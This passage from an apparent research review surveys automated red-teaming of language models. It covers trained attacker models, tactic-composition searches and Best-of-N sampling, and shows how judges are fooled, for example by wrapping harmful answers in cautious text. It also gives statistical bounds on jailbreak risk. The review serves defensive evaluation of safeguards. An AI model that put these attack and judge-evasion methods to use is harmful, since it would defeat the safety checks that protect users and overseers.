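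The targets were Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12b-it, without separate classifiers. Training raised the attacker's success rate on the new goals from 20.87% to 29.35%, a much smaller gain than the rise from 34% to 85% on familiar goals. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because success was judged by programs on the new goals and by a language model on the familiar ones. For some new goals, success was zero both before and after training because the generated instructions left out a detail that the program checked for.

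Another version of the attacker reached 37.8% on the new goals. The researchers had chosen their main version by its results on familiar goals, and this favoured an attacker that generalised less well. Success on some new goals also peaked early in training, which suggests that the attacker began to specialise in the goals it was trained on.

On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained attackers. Rewarding diversity during training made attacks more varied and more successful on new goals in one setting, but it made training less stable, and some runs collapsed into very poor attackers.

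### Written policies instead of lists of examples

A developer can also widen an attacker's goals by describing classes of harm. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker the written definitions of Llama Guard's 14 categories and let it choose what to ask for within each one. They argue that a fixed list of harmful requests can't capture every risk.

Their results show how much the choice of goals can matter. Without training, the attacker got a harmful answer from Llama 3 8B for every goal on the HarmBench list, using up to 30 prompts per goal. With the written policies, it succeeded on only nine of the 14 categories for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. The standard for success was stricter there, since more than 10% of the prompts in a category had to get a harmful answer in all five sampled responses. But the perfect HarmBench score would not have shown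 that some categories were much harder to attack than others.

Hu and colleagues then trained the attacker on pairs of more and less successful prompts from the nine categories. Success rose two- to fourfold, both on those categories and on ones absent from training, and four of the five remaining categories passed the standard. With more than 3,000 training examples per category, performance on the unseen categories fell. Like the NVIDIA attacker, this one improved on new goals at first, then became too specialised as training continued.

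Removing similar examples from the training data made the attacks more varied. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B without a separate classifier, where the last column is the average number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts in each category:

| Attacker | Categories that passed | Average success | Topics per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 |
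| Trained on examples chosen at random | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 |
| Trained after removing some similar examples | 13 of 14 | 54.9% | 216 |
| Trained after removing more similar examples | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346 |

The attacker that covered by far the most topics succeeded in one fewer category of harm than the attacker that covered the fewest. A developer who chose between them by topic diversity alone would have picked the one that succeeded in fewer categories.

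The loss may be smaller than it sounds. The researchers generated 20,000 prompts per category, so a category with 1,800 successful prompts would miss the 10% threshold even though the attacker had found weaknesses there. The change from 13 categories to 12 could also come from one category near that threshold. For finding failures before release, it would be more useful to count the categories with any confirmed success and report the success rate for each.

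### Choosing among documented attacks

Zymet and colleagues, at the bank Capital One, approach the problem from the opposite direction. They want a search to make full use of attacks that people have already documented. Their collection contains about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 tactics, and one request with two tactics gives more than 8 trillion combinations. An earlier method, WildTeaming, chose combinations at random. Adaptive Instruction Composition learns which ones are likely to work:

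1. Draw 500 combinations at random.
2. Have a small neural network estimate each one's chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is.
3. Draw a score for each from the range of plausible values, and pick the highest.
4. Have an attacker model write a prompt from that combination, send it to the target, and judge the answer.
5. Update the network, and block the combination from reuse if it succeeded.

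The search draws each combination's score at random, which gives uncertain combinations a chance to beat those with a better record. A combination with an estimate of 0.3 and little uncertainty will nearly always score about 0.3. One with an estimate of 0.2 and a lot of uncertainty may sometimes score 0.5, and the search will then try it. A developer can adjust how much the uncertainty matters, to favour either exploring uncertain combinations or reusing successful ones.

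The main experiments used one tactic per request, which gives about 670 million combinations rather than trillions. These are the results of 10,000 attempts against Llama-3-70B, which had no separate classifier:

| | Random choice | Learned, favouring exploration | Learned, favouring success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Distinct requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
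| Average similarity between requests | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.240 |

Learning clearly helped. The version that favoured exploration found over 50% more distinct requests than random choice, and they were barely more similar to one another. The version that favoured success is harder to assess because it also found more distinct requests than random choice, but they were more alike. It used each successful request about four times on average, with different tactics.

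The network groups similar requests and tactics together, so it can score combinations that the system has never tried. This makes a huge collection searchable, but it could also lead the search to neglect an unusual combination if similar ones all failed. In 10,000 attempts, the system scores at most 5 million of the 670 million combinations.

The collection also limits the attacker model, which can improvise when it writes a prompt but always gets its instructions from requests and tactics that people have already recorded. Zymet and colleagues acknowledge that other systems, such as AutoDAN-Turbo, can learn tactics from scratch that may be new to red-teaming. A developer could add those tactics to the collection, and the learned search could then test them against thousands of different requests.

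## What a search can prove

A search that tries thousands of combinations ends with a count of successes, and that count depends on the judge as well as the target. A judge can flag a harmless answer as a success or miss a harmful one, and both errors affect the reported rate:

reported rate = true rate × (share of harmful answers the judge catches) + (1 − true rate) × (share of harmless answers it flags)

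*ATTCK-R* (2026) checked judges against 279 conversations labelled by two cybersecurity PhD students, and estimated error rates of about 12% for false positives and 15% for false negatives. At those rates, a system that gives harmful answers 5% of the time would appear to do so 15.7% of the time, and a system that never gives them would appear to do so 12% of the time. Judge errors therefore distort the results most for the strongest defences.

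### How often judges are wrong

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers from HarmBench. One was the benchmark's own classifier, and the others were small general-purpose language models with instructions to grade. The last column follows from Gao's figures and gives the attack success rate that each judge would report for the same answers:

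| Judge | Share of flags that were correct | Share of harmful answers caught | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

A researcher could report 3% or 53% for the same attacks just by choosing a different judge. Larger models would probably do better, and Gao did not tune the grading instructions.

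Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the share of flags that were correct. This works poorly against a strong defence, because that share falls as harmful answers become rarer. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. If only 5% of answers were harmful, it would report about 20%, and Gao's correction would lower this to only 17%. A better correction uses the judge's two error rates:

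true rate ≈ (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

This recovers the 5%, but only if the judge makes errors as often on the new answers as it did on the labelled ones.

Attacks can change those error rates. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 answers that an automated judge had scored as harmful. The answers came from attacks on four language models without separate classifiers. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The paper's text gives the share as 78%, but the counts fit its finding that answers became rarer at each higher level of harm.

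The researchers then tried four other judges on a balanced subset of these answers, and several did little better than guessing. This was a hard test because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals. The result suggests that a second automated judge may add little, though it doesn't show that judges fail on ordinary answers.

Human review can also lower a success rate considerably. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed on 100% of goals when the judge only checked for refusal phrases. The rate fell to 50% when a language model graded the answers, and to 42% in an informal human review.

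### Attackers that satisfy the judge

An attack can benefit from a judge's mistakes just by making enough attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. After 1,000 attempts at a goal, there is a 63% chance of at least one false success, and after 10,000 it is almost certain. Schwinn and colleagues found this problem in Best-of-N, which sends many random variations of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after correction. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

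Using a judge's scores to optimise an attack can make this worse. Schwinn and colleagues followed several attacks, including one that used a judge's scores directly. Human ratings of harm stayed largely flat as the prompts were optimised.

Judges can also miss obvious harm. Gao added harmless text around harmful answers without changing the answers. This reversed between 57% and 100% of the language-model judges' correct verdicts, but only 3.4% of the HarmBench classifier's. An attack that used the classifier's weights reversed 21 of 30. Two annotators reviewed 80 of the answers with added text, and after Gao settled five disagreements, all 80 still counted as harmful. A model that surrounds harmful content with cautious language could therefore look safer than it is.

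The hardest errors to notice are those the judge shares with the classifier. If both learn from the same labelled examples, they may both classify a kind of harm missing from those examples as harmless. An attacker that finds it gets past the classifier, but the judge records the attack as a failure, so the attacker earns no reward for continuing.

Suppose the classifier and the judge each miss 10% of harmful exchanges. If their mistakes are independent, the judge catches 90% of what the classifier misses, and the measured miss rate is 9%. If they miss the same exchanges, the measured rate is zero. Changing the judge is a partial check for shared mistakes. When Pahwa and colleagues did this, the guards they had trained kept the same ranking.

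A panel of judges helps less if its members make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues measured how accurate each of four judges was on answers that the other three all got wrong. For three of the judges, accuracy fell from between 51% and 59% overall to between 17% and 30% on those answers. It would not have fallen if the judges' mistakes were independent.

### Apparent successes against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

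In an outside study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests, using four families of attack: tree search over many prompts, repeated refinement of a prompt, one-off persuasion, and fixed disguises. The fixed disguises were almost useless. The study also shows how much the judges can change a result. Franco did not model production filters, but Fable 5 returned nothing to 44% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts. It is unclear whether the model or a classifier stopped them, so the targets may have been partly guarded.

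A fast automated scorer flagged apparent successes during the attacks. In the June 2026 version, three judge models reviewed each one, and Franco counted it if at least two rated the answer harmful. This left 1,620 successes against Opus 4.8 and 702 against Fable 5. A later revision used five judges and required four harmful ratings, which reduced the counts to 1,315 and 620. The revision's figures imply about 5,300 apparent successes against the two models, so the judges confirmed roughly 37%.

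Despite the stricter rule, confirmed successes for repeated refinement against Fable 5 rose from 162 to 177, because the panel's members had also changed. One of the original judges had confirmed 99–100% of the attempts it reviewed, so an attempt usually needed confirmation from only one of the other two.

Without the review, repeated refinement would have wrongly ranked above tree search as an attack on Opus 4.8. Only 15.5% of refinement's apparent successes survived the review, compared with 54.4% of tree search's. This implies that refinement's success rate fell from about 49% to 7.7%, and tree search's from about 16% to 8.5%.

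The revision also added Fable 5.1. These are the success rates of tree search and persuasion combined, under different rules for the five judges:

| Judges who had to agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least three | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 did best under every rule, so that result doesn't depend on where Franco set the threshold. The order of the other two targets does depend on the threshold, and Fable 5.1 also faced a different attacker model. Across all three targets, one judge confirmed 20.0% of the apparent successes it reviewed, while another confirmed 66.5%.

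The study has no large human audit of these results. In a small manual check of answers from Fable 5.1, about a fifth began with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, then supplied the harmful content anyway. A reviewer who read only the openings would have wrongly rejected them. Franco also points out that the panel saw only what the first scorer had flagged, so it could remove false successes but not recover real ones that the scorer had missed.

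### When a search finds nothing

A search with no successes still leaves some chance of failure. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound on p with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 10,000 attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 0.03%. At that rate, another 10,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success, so the test can't rule out that an attacker making the same number of attempts would very probably succeed. To show with 95% confidence that a million attempts have less than a 5% chance of producing any success, a developer would need to run about 58 million attempts and see every one fail.

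Some statistical methods hide this uncertainty. The bootstrap estimates a margin of error by resampling the results, so a test with no successes gets an interval from zero to zero. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports such a case, in which the exact 95% upper bound was 3.6%.

The bound also applies only to the kind of attempt tested. In Franco's revised results, 17 of 46,956 fixed disguises (0.04%) worked against Fable 5, while tree search succeeded on 5.02% of requests. Each tree search tries several prompts, which explains part of the gap. But a developer who tested only fixed disguises would have had a precise estimate that left out the risk from tree search.

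Adaptive attackers violate the assumption of independence because they base each attempt on earlier replies, so the chance of success changes as the search continues. An attacker that is still learning could fail 10,000 times and then succeed within the next hundred attempts. An attacker that is stuck could send 10,000 versions of the same idea, which provide little more evidence than a single attempt. If the attempts consist of 100 ideas with 100 versions each, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the bound is about 3% instead of 0.03%.

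For an adaptive attacker, it is safer to count complete runs than individual attempts, with each run starting afresh on the same budget. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 attempts into 20 independent runs of 500, and none succeeds. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is then about 14% per run. This bound applies only to that attacker with 500 attempts per run, not with 5,000.

### Kinds of failure not yet seen

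When a search does succeed, its rarest findings can show how much it has left to find. The Good–Turing estimate, which dates from 1953, uses the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next success is a new kind ≈ kinds seen once ÷ number of successes

If 40 kinds of failure appear only once among 1,000 successes, an estimated 4% of future successes will be new kinds of failure. A search that had already found nearly everything would have found most kinds several times. The number of remaining kinds is unknown, because the 4% could consist of 40 kinds that each account for 0.1% of successes or 400 kinds that each account for 0.01%.

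According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's worst-case average squared error is about 0.61 divided by the number of observations. For 1,000 successes, that corresponds to a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is large compared with an estimate of 4%.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If every distinct prompt is its own kind, nearly all of them will appear once and the estimate will be close to 100%. If prompts are grouped into six broad families and each has appeared many times, the estimate will be zero. Developers should therefore choose the definition before they see the results.

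*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) applies the same method to several searchers, estimating for each one the chance that its next request will find something new. A developer could use these estimates to decide which attacker in a population should get more queries. The calculation assumes independent attempts from an unchanging distribution, so the developer would have to freeze the attackers before sampling from them.

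The Good–Turing estimate doesn't cover failures that the attackers can't produce. If a weakness appears only in a language they never use, they will never find it. Running the same attackers for longer could bring the estimate close to zero even though the weakness remains.

### From small budgets to large ones

Developers often want to predict what an attacker could achieve with more attempts than they can run themselves. The prediction depends on whether the attacker needs to succeed once or consistently, a distinction that *The Great Pretender* (2026) makes. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of working, at least one of ten will succeed 99.9% of the time, but all ten will succeed only 0.1% of the time. Most forecasts concern an attacker who needs one success.

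Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that every harmful request has its own chance of success per attempt. They describe the spread of those chances with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from a small number of attempts at each request. The forecast for a larger number N is then

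success within N ≈ 1 − (1 − success within n) × (n ÷ N)^α

A small α means many requests are very hard to get answered, so the success rate rises slowly with more attempts. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84% when α is 0.4 and 68% when α is 0.1.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on language models without a separate classifier. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the chance of success within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66. They also found that an attack with a lower success rate on the first attempt can overtake a stronger one by the fifteenth, so results from single attempts may rank attacks wrongly.

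Other results suggest caution about using the formula more widely. Its forecast approaches 100% as N grows, which implies that every request will eventually succeed. In the data for *Depth, Not Breadth*, many requests never succeeded in 100 attempts, while others succeeded almost every time. A version of the statistical model that allowed some requests to have no chance of success still failed to match results it should have reproduced, so the paper draws no conclusions beyond 100 attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) tested budgets of around 10,000 attempts and found that success did not follow a fixed power law. It also reports that having only 400 prompts limited most of the fits.

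Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across different queries instead of repeated attempts. Even a query that usually gets a refusal may have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They measure that chance, p, for every query in a test set and convert it to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

One method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores and extends it to predict the score of the most dangerous query in a much larger set. Unlike the simple 3 ÷ n bound, this method can use the near-misses from a search that found nothing.

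Jones and colleagues tested Claude models without separate classifiers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of set sizes, forecasts for the most dangerous query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true risk anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The researchers also assume that attackers don't adapt and that later queries come from the same distribution as the test set.

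*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that risk estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries reliably predicted the risk in the other 70%. But the set consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, so the result is weak evidence that such estimates would predict the risk from unfamiliar kinds of request.

### Planting weaknesses

Nobody has a complete list of a classifier's real weaknesses, but a developer can estimate how many a search finds by planting known flaws and counting how many the attackers discover without being told what they are. If they find 15 of 20, the estimated coverage is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%. If the same search also found 30 real weaknesses, the estimate would be about 40 real weaknesses in total, assuming that they were as easy to find as the planted ones.

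This is a more direct test than counting categories. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines its coverage score as how many of six threat categories the search reaches. A search could reach all six and still miss most of the weaknesses in each.

Software researchers already use planted flaws to test their tools. *ROSA* (2025) tested a tool that looks for backdoors, or hidden ways into a program, on a benchmark of seven authentic and ten synthetic ones. The synthetic backdoors followed the approach of an earlier study, in which students had inserted backdoors into a file-transfer program. The tool's developers then searched the programs without knowing how the backdoors worked. Including authentic backdoors helps address the worry that artificial ones are unusually easy to find.

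Planting flaws can also test a defence directly. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) used 61 seeded defects across six classes to test automated checks on software proofs. The checks initially accepted 14 of them. The overall catch rate of 77% does not show that the checks stopped every defect in two classes but missed all ten in two others. After repairs, the checks accepted none of the 14, although new defects of the same kinds would be a stronger test.

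No published test appears to plant weaknesses in a safety classifier and count how many an attacker finds. A developer could train a separate copy to let through certain kinds of harmful request, then check that each flaw works. A different team would run the attackers. If a population of agents, a single agent and human testers all attacked the same flawed copies with comparable budgets, the developer could compare their coverage directly. The developer could also plant a weakness in a language that the attackers don't normally use, which would expose a gap that Good–Turing can't detect.

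Making the planted flaws realistic would be difficult. Training a classifier to miss one kind of request could change its behaviour on others, and the flaw might be broader and easier to find than an accidental one. Copying real weaknesses from earlier versions would help, as long as the attackers hadn't already learned about them. Even then, the test would only measure coverage of the kinds of weakness somebody had thought to plant.
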